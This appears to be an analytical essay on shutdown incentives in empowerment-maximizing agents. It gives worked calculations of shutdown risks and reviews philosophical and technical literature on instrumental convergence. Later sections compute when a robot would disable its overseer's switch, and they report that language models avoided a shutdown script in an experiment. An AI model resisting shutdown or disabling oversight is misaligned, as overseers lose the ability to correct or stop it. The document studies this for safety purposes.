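Suppose someone offers to fit the robot with a lamp that it could sense and switch without using up a move. The lamp would double the robot's outcomes from 61 to 122 and raise its score from 5.93 to 6.93 bits. Fitting it carries a probability p of permanent shutdown. A robot that maximizes its expected score in bits accepts if

(1 − p) × 6.93 > 5.93

This is true for any p below 1/6.93, or 14.4 per cent. A robot that maximized its expected number of options would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, because it would be comparing 122 options with 61. (The limit is 50.4 per cent if the one remaining reading of a switched-off robot counts as an option.)

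Because shutdown has a finite score, a large enough finite gain can offset any risk of it short of certainty. To offset a 99 per cent risk, the robot would need a position worth more than 593 bits.

The world may not contain a position good enough to compensate for a given risk. If the robot had no lamp and the floor had only 100 cells, no state could have more than 6.64 bits of empowerment, so a robot with 5.93 bits would accept a risk of at most 10.7 per cent. It would refuse larger risks only because the world is too small to offer enough in return.

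Under the greedy rule, no gain can compensate for certain shutdown on the next step either, because the agent would not be running to benefit from it. An agent that adds up its scores over time can accept certain shutdown if it comes late enough. Suppose the robot must choose between staying in the closed room permanently and spending a fixed number of steps on the open floor before a certain, permanent shutdown. If it earns its full score at every step until shutdown, it would choose the open floor when the stay lasts at least 8 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, or at least 77 steps with a factor of 0.99.

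In general, an agent with E bits will accept a risk of up to 1/(E + 1) to double its options. The limit is 50 per cent with two options and 4.8 per cent with a million, so an agent becomes more cautious as it gains options. The risk still accumulates over repeated offers. If the robot took ten such offers in a row, each at the highest risk it would accept, its chance of still running would be 5.93/15.93, or 37 per cent. A robot that counted options instead of bits would have about one chance in a thousand of still running.

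### The choice of scale

A state with more options also has more bits, so a robot that knew exactly what would follow each action would make the same choices whether it counted options or measured them in bits. The two measures can lead to different choices only when the robot has to weigh a chance of one outcome against a chance of another.

One could also use the logarithm of empowerment as the score. An agent that is off has zero empowerment, so its score would be log₂ 0, or minus infinity. Any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of shutdown would then have an expected value of minus infinity, which no finite gain could offset. On this scale, permanent shutdown is catastrophic in all four senses.

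The table gives the highest risk of permanent shutdown that the robot would accept for each of three gains, depending on what it maximizes.

| Quantity whose expected value the robot maximizes | Value when off | To double its options on the open floor | To leave the closed room | To end the oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 50.4% | 86.7% | 48.3% |
| Empowerment in bits | 0 | 14.4% | 46.6% | 15.7% |
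| log₂(empowerment + 0.01) | −6.64 | 2.4% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| log₂(empowerment) | Minus infinity | None | None | None |

An infinite penalty would not make a robot reliably cautious. Every real machine has some chance of breaking down whatever it does. If every available action carried some risk of permanent shutdown, they would all have an expected value of minus infinity, and the robot would have no reason to prefer a 1 per cent risk to a 99 per cent one. Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm, as in the third row, avoids the infinity, but the robot's caution then depends on the constant the designer chooses. With 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the robot would accept a risk of at most 1.0 per cent to double its options.

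One information-theoretic reason to measure empowerment in bits is that the bits of independent devices add up. Two lamps with separate switches give an agent 1 bit each and 2 bits together. This additivity does not determine how much risk an agent should take. Researchers who average empowerment over possible next states are in effect judging risks by expected bits, and on that scale permanent shutdown is a large but limited loss.

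### Options as a means and as an end

The usual argument is that machines will avoid shutdown for instrumental reasons, because staying on helps them get something else they want. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The theorems of Turner and colleagues on optimal policies are part of this argument. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) stresses that Russell made the claim for "more or less" any objective, not every one. Conitzer is interested in one exception, a machine whose main goal is to be switched off.

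Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can also be intrinsic, so that an agent seeks control even when control brings no immediate reward. They start from Self-AIXI, a version of the idealized agent AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. One term in its objective, D, measures how far these predictions are from the best possible policy. Hayashi and Takahashi show that this term also appears in an estimate of empowerment:

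estimated empowerment = I(A;S) − D

As the agent learns, D falls to zero and the estimate rises. They conclude that an ideal reward-maximizing agent also maximizes empowerment.

The equation supports a weaker conclusion, because the quantity being estimated can still be small when D reaches zero and the estimate becomes exact. A robot in the closed room could learn to predict its own actions perfectly without gaining any reason to leave. Hayashi and Takahashi also illustrate intrinsic power-seeking with an agent that chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one offering many possible actions and the other few. The agent prefers the first for its "greater potential for discovering valuable future strategies", which is an instrumental reason. They present no experiments, and they assume that the agent has unlimited computing power and that its hypotheses include the true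 environment.

This derivation is unnecessary for an agent built only to maximize empowerment. Its designer made having options the final goal, so the agent prefers to keep them for their own sake.

Hayashi and Takahashi treat empowerment and curiosity as closely related, but the two can lead agents to respond differently to being stopped. Conitzer cites experiments by Yuri Burda and colleagues in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in video games, although death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar. Familiarity does not lower an empowerment maximizer's score, so it does not have this reason to avoid a restart. Jung and colleagues' simulated taxi even had higher empowerment near a destination where it could trigger a restart.

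An agent could also come to value options for their own sake without anyone intending it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can happen with any means to an end. In the paper's example, an agent waits in a first state, passes through a second with a penalty of 1, reaches a third that gives a large reward, and then returns to the first. It can also stay in the second state indefinitely.

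Suppose the reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Going round the loop earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. If training mistakenly gives the second state a reward of 5 because it leads to something good, the loop appears to earn 1.03 per step, while staying in the second state appears to earn 5 per step. So the agent stays there and actually loses 1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible result.

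They note that designers often deliberately reward means to speed up learning, and that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can reward means as if they were ends, because people choose things for what those things lead to. If a designer rewarded a robot for its empowerment to help it learn a task, the robot could end up collecting options instead of doing the task.

### Objections to the instrumental argument

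Several philosophers argue that even if staying on would be useful to an agent, it does not follow that the agent will resist shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that agents usually have many goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies this to self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another.

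This objection applies only if a designer gives the agent a goal besides empowerment, because otherwise nothing weighs against its options. Suppose the grid robot received a bonus worth 6 bits for shutting down when asked. It would comply on the open floor, where it scores 5.93 bits, but not after gaining the lamp, which raises its score to 6.93 bits. A larger bonus would make it comply in both cases, but could also give it a reason to provoke shutdown requests.

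Thorstad's second argument is that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the unpleasant things it picks up, but prefers to drop them when asked. An agent that cares about people might likewise prefer to shut down when asked, and it might also take the request as evidence that continuing would do serious harm.

Evidence of harm matters to an empowerment maximizer only if the harm would reduce its own options. Suppose an overseer asks a robot to shut down for three steps because of a power surge. With a ten-step horizon, the robot would agree if it inferred from the request that staying on carried more than a 12.4 per cent chance of permanent damage. If the overseer asked it to shut down permanently because it was endangering other people, the request would give it no reason to agree.

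Thorstad uses this argument against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley considers agents that can make someone more or less likely to press their shutdown button. He proves that, under six conditions, such an agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows its interference with the button, not about having interfered. Thorstad doubts that an agent that respects people's wishes would meet this condition. An empowerment maximizer meets it because its score depends on the state it reaches and not on how it got there.

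Thorstad also raises two objections to arguments that agents are likely to have goals that favour survival. Turner and colleagues count how many ways of assigning rewards to states would favour staying on, but Thorstad replies that little can be inferred from such counts about a particular agent's values. A related theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, which Thorstad finds implausible for systems that learn general concepts. Neither objection affects an agent known to maximize empowerment, since its objective is fixed, though both are relevant to whether ordinary training would produce such an agent.

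In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2025) argues that the instrumental argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. A numerical score provides most of that account, since an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected score, but the choice of scale still matters. Accepting a 30 per cent risk of shutdown to gain the lamp promotes the robot's goal if the robot maximizes the expected number of options, but not if it maximizes expected bits.

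#### A trap with many options

Thorstad also describes a thought experiment, Dreamland, in which a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. An agent inside can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. By the counting argument, most agents should want to enter, so designers could neutralize dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad considers the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states were all much alike and treat them as little different from shutdown, but this reply undermines the counting argument itself.

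An empowerment maximizer could not make this reply, because its score gives equal weight to all the outcomes it can distinguish. If the grid robot had enough buttons to choose among 62 states in one step and could sense which state it was in, it would score 5.95 bits in Dreamland and prefer it to the open floor at a horizon of five steps. At ten steps it could reach 221 cells on the open floor, so it would prefer Dreamland only if it could choose among at least 222 states there.

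Dreamland would keep the robot away from the outside world but would not make it accept being switched off. If someone cut its power there, the robot would lose 5.95 bits of empowerment, slightly more than on the open floor.

### From a low score to resistance

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but does not try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. This objection applies fully even when options are the final goal. Nobody can say what counts as a loss for an agent with unknown desires, but an empowerment maximizer's losses are lost options, so one can calculate when resistance is worthwhile.

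Suppose the cable of the overseer's switch runs through the corner of a large room, and the robot can protect itself only by standing there. From the corner it can reach 21 cells, which gives it an empowerment of 4.39 bits, compared with 5.93 bits in the middle of the room. It would guard the cable only if the risk of permanent shutdown in the middle was above 26 per cent, and would otherwise prefer to leave the overseer in control.

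The robot's choice also depends on what happens if it fails to disable the switch. Suppose the robot can pull a lever that disconnects the switch, but the overseer may notice and cut the power at once. If the robot does nothing, the overseer will shut it down with probability q, so doing nothing scores (1 − q) × 5.93 bits. If the overseer notices with probability d, pulling the lever scores (1 − d) × 5.93 bits. The robot therefore pulls the lever whenever d is less than q.

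If the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent, a fairly attentive overseer can deter the robot from pulling the lever. If shutdown is certain, the robot will pull it even with a 99 per cent chance of being caught. Punishment cannot deter it, because shutdown already scores zero and no outcome scores lower. Telling the robot that shutdown is certain therefore removes its reason for restraint, unless it has no means of escape.

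The robot will try to prevent its shutdown only if its forward model predicts both the shutdown and that pulling the lever will prevent it. A robot with a wrong model may ignore a lever that works or pull one that does nothing. Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave more choices later, but not towards survival as such. The robot that gambles on the lamp is consistent with this, because it risks its survival to gain more options.

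Success depends on what the robot can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a system's potential to affect the outside world as a combination of capability, autonomy and access. A program that understood exactly how its overseer would stop it, but had read-only access to the relevant computer, could not change the settings itself, though it might still persuade a person to change them.

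Thorstad argues that an agent's preference for keeping its options open does not show that it would go as far as disempowering humanity to keep them, and notes Gallow's point that doing so might leave it with fewer agents to interact with. The grid robot would have this reason to keep the overseer who held up cards. It would have no such reason to keep a person who only blocked its way, since it places no value on the person's welfare.

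Systems that do not value options can also resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

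The models had been told to finish a task, which is enough to explain why they carried on. An experiment could separate this motive from a preference for options by shutting a model down only after it had solved every problem. A model that cared only about the task would then have no reason to resist, while an empowerment maximizer would still lose as many options as before.
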